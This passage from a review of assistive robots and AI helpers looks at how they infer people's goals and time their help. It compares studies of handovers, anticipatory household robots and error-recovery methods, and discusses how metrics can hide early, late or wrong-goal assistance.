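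The questionnaires showed no significant differences, and the researchers didn't correct their tests for the number of comparisons. Both versions had below-average usability scores and needed about one reset per trial. The study supports steering as a practical way to use longer sequences, but a robot working near people's hands would need some other protection against collisions.

In a separate test that varied the amount of training data, the robot handled objects without error after 20 demonstrations but needed up to 60 to learn handovers reliably. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training included plenty of object handling but no work with people.

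### What early help does to people

*Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing evidence about how early help affects people. Twenty participants each spent about an hour building and painting a wooden birdhouse while a mobile robot brought and took away materials. The robot used the person's upper-body movements to decide when to approach, when to stretch out its arm and when to finish a handover.

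The programs that made these timing decisions were 98 to 99% accurate on recorded data, but with live participants, an observer rated 37% of handovers as bad and 46% as good. Bad timing was the most common problem, affecting 12 of the 20 participants during assembly and 15 during painting. This was mainly because the robot mistook ordinary gluing or painting gestures for a signal and interrupted. In interviews, ten people mentioned timing errors, and six of them said they felt rushed or that the robot seemed impatient.

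The high accuracy on recordings is misleading for two reasons. The researchers labelled the whole five seconds before each event as the right time to act, so a signal five seconds early counted as correct. They also discarded many of the moments when the robot should do nothing, to balance the two kinds of example, but such moments are far more common in real work. A robot that checks ten times a second and is wrong in 2% of those checks would give 12 false signals in a minute of uninterrupted painting.

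The robot was also bad at recovering, because once it decided that a handover was over, it stopped watching while it tucked in its arm. If the person then tried to give it something, it couldn't respond. This problem was the most common one in the first stage and affected 11 participants.

Trust averaged 3.54 in this study and 4.10 in an earlier one where a hidden person controlled the robot (p = 0.002). Timing probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the operator also chose better places for handovers and adapted to each participant.

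### Late help and repeated switching

Late help is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, the cautious robot helped only 31% of the time. Waiting for a request is also risky. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) found that people who hesitated to ask for help performed worse and had a worse experience. But six participants said that prompt help can be annoying, and that experts may want the robot to wait longer. An AI could wait longer before helping people who rarely need it.

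Switching between goals can be worse than any single wrong choice. In the MindZero grid task, each step the assistant takes and then reverses delays it by two steps, and switching kept it from ever picking anything up.

A person's reactions can multiply such errors. *Robots That Take Initiative* tests household robots that move objects to where they expect the user will need them. Two older methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, do well when researchers score their predictions against a fixed recording of someone's day. In the new test, a language model plays the user and can accept each action, undo it or move the object elsewhere. The table also includes GAP, the paper's own method, and an ideal robot that knows what the user will do next.

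| Method | F₁ score on recordings | F₁ score with a responding user | Net actions saved | User's actions disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2% | 18% |
| STREAK | 0.68 | 0.002 | −160% | 11% |
| GAP | not reported | 0.39 | 18% | 12% |
| Ideal robot | not reported | 0.62 | 44% | 8% |

Net actions saved are the actions the robot spares the user minus those the user takes to undo its work. A score of −160% means the user had to take 2.6 times as many actions as without a robot. STREAK's mistakes put objects in unfamiliar places, which led to more mistakes. It also learned every five days from a record that included its own errors.

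With a simpler simulated user who never deliberately undid anything, STREAK saved 20% of actions. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the user responds, and it would take tests with real households to find out which simulation is more realistic. Either way, a designer can't judge from a score on recordings whether a robot will save work.

### Four errors compared

The next table lists the errors and the harm each one does, using the grid where possible. Acting too early on the right goal does no harm in the grid, because the AI loses nothing by reaching A before the person.

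| Error | Common causes | Signs | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Arbitrary tie-breaking, a missing goal, a β that is too high | The person goes elsewhere, pushes back or undoes the action | From nothing to 12 steps in the grid; more if the action is irreversible | Drop the goal but keep any work that is still useful |
| Right goal, too early | The moments before a request look like ordinary work | The person keeps working and ignores the offer | Interruptions, feeling rushed | Move back, keep the object ready and keep watching |
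| Right goal, too late | A threshold that is too high, waiting to be asked | The person waits or does the work alone | Five steps in the grid; sometimes the whole benefit | Start with hedged actions; lower the threshold if mistakes are cheap |
| Repeated switching | A belief that hovers around one threshold, unstable predictions | Several changes of plan while the person does the same thing | Two steps for each reversed step; possibly no help at all | Use a lower threshold for dropping a goal than for adopting it |

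If someone ignores a screwdriver that a robot offers, the robot may have brought the wrong tool or offered the right one too early. Suppose the robot was 90% sure of the tool, and people who want it aren't ready for it 30% of the time. Assume too that people always ignore a wrong tool and always take the right one when they are ready. The probability that the offer is ignored is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the probability that the tool is wrong rises from 10% to 0.1 ÷ 0.37 = 27%. The robot is still more likely to be early than to have the wrong tool, so it should wait with the screwdriver instead of fetching another tool.

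### Recovering from a wrong commitment

A robot can recover from a wrong inference only if it keeps checking that inference after acting on it. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, built this check into a robot that helps with assembly. The robot normally pushes parts together by itself. If it infers that the person wants to guide its arm by hand, for example to fix a failed assembly, it reaches towards them. It then tracks separately whether the person wanted this, and goes back to its own work if they didn't. Huang and colleagues also warn that if a robot treats the person's intention as fixed, it may settle on one too early and miss the person's move to the next task.

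*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that when a person physically corrects a robot, the moment they choose to do it, combined with the first contact, helps to predict where they want the robot to go before the correction is finished. The benefit was larger for early corrections than for late ones. The method isn't yet part of a robot's live planning, so how much time it would save is unknown.

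An AI also has to decide how much to learn from a rejection. GAP, the household robot, keeps many guesses about what the user is doing. If the user exactly reverses one of its actions, it multiplies the weight of the guesses behind that action by

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + p)

where p is how typical the action is of the goal. If p is 0.5, a single reversal divides the weight by about 500. The goal stays possible, but this is a drastic response if the robot was merely early. GAP partly allows for this by separately adjusting how far ahead of time it acts. It also avoids repeating an action for a while after the user rejects it.

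When the researchers deleted rejected actions from the training data for the simpler simulated user, the robot saved 14.3 percentage points fewer actions and disrupted 19.1 points more. They suspect that the remaining data no longer resembled the situations the robot's own mistakes create, so the robot had no examples of how to recover from them.

Users can be forgiving if the assistant corrects a mistake quickly. This is easier when the mistake is wrong guidance, which is much easier to ignore than a robot arm in the way. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that follows a task through a camera and offers guidance. When one participant reached for cinnamon, the assistant predicted they wanted the banana slices beside it, but corrected itself once they picked up the cinnamon. The participant who reported this didn't treat it as a serious problem, and 95% of the 20 participants rated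 the timing as acceptable or better.

### Which measures reveal the errors

Final accuracy measures whether the AI has the right goal at the end. In the grid, every AI that keeps watching would get a perfect score, because it gives A a probability above 0.999 by the time the person gets there, whether the AI itself reaches A on step 13, 18 or 21.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of time steps in which the AI had the wrong goal, which counts errors along the way but doesn't show how the AI acted on them. One of several measures Ghose and colleagues use for their cooking robot is how soon it first names the right goal after the person changes their mind, but they note that this can be luck. They therefore also report when the robot makes its last wrong guess. That measure can be too harsh, because a brief slip near the end counts as much as being wrong throughout. Counting the extra steps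 a task takes comes closer to measuring the harm. In their kitchen, the partners take turns, so a robot that did nothing useful would roughly double the length of the task.

None of these measures is designed to detect help that comes before the person is ready. To detect it, a test has to include long periods when the AI should do nothing, like the five minutes beside a motionless partner, and count false starts. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with videos in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, comparing AI systems that watch a scene and decide when to step in. They measured how well each system's responses matched the right moments using an F₁ score, which falls both when a system misses a chance to help and when it responds at the wrong time. They also counted the responses per minute that matched none of those moments.

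The F₁ score and the rate of unwanted responses can each mislead on their own. When the systems had only a general role to follow, Dispider made the fewest unwanted responses, but its F₁ score was 1.09% because it hardly ever helped at the right time. LiveStar came within 1.47 percentage points of the best F₁ score but made 7.65 unwanted responses per minute, compared with 0.18 for Yang and colleagues' own system. The people in the videos couldn't react to the systems, so the test can't measure how much work an unwanted response creates or how well a system recovers from one.

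Averages over different goals can also hide an error. Xu and colleagues tested a smaller model on a chair that people could assemble in two orders, starting with either the seat or the back. Its average success rate was 50%, but it succeeded only with people who used one of the orders. The training data contained both orders equally.
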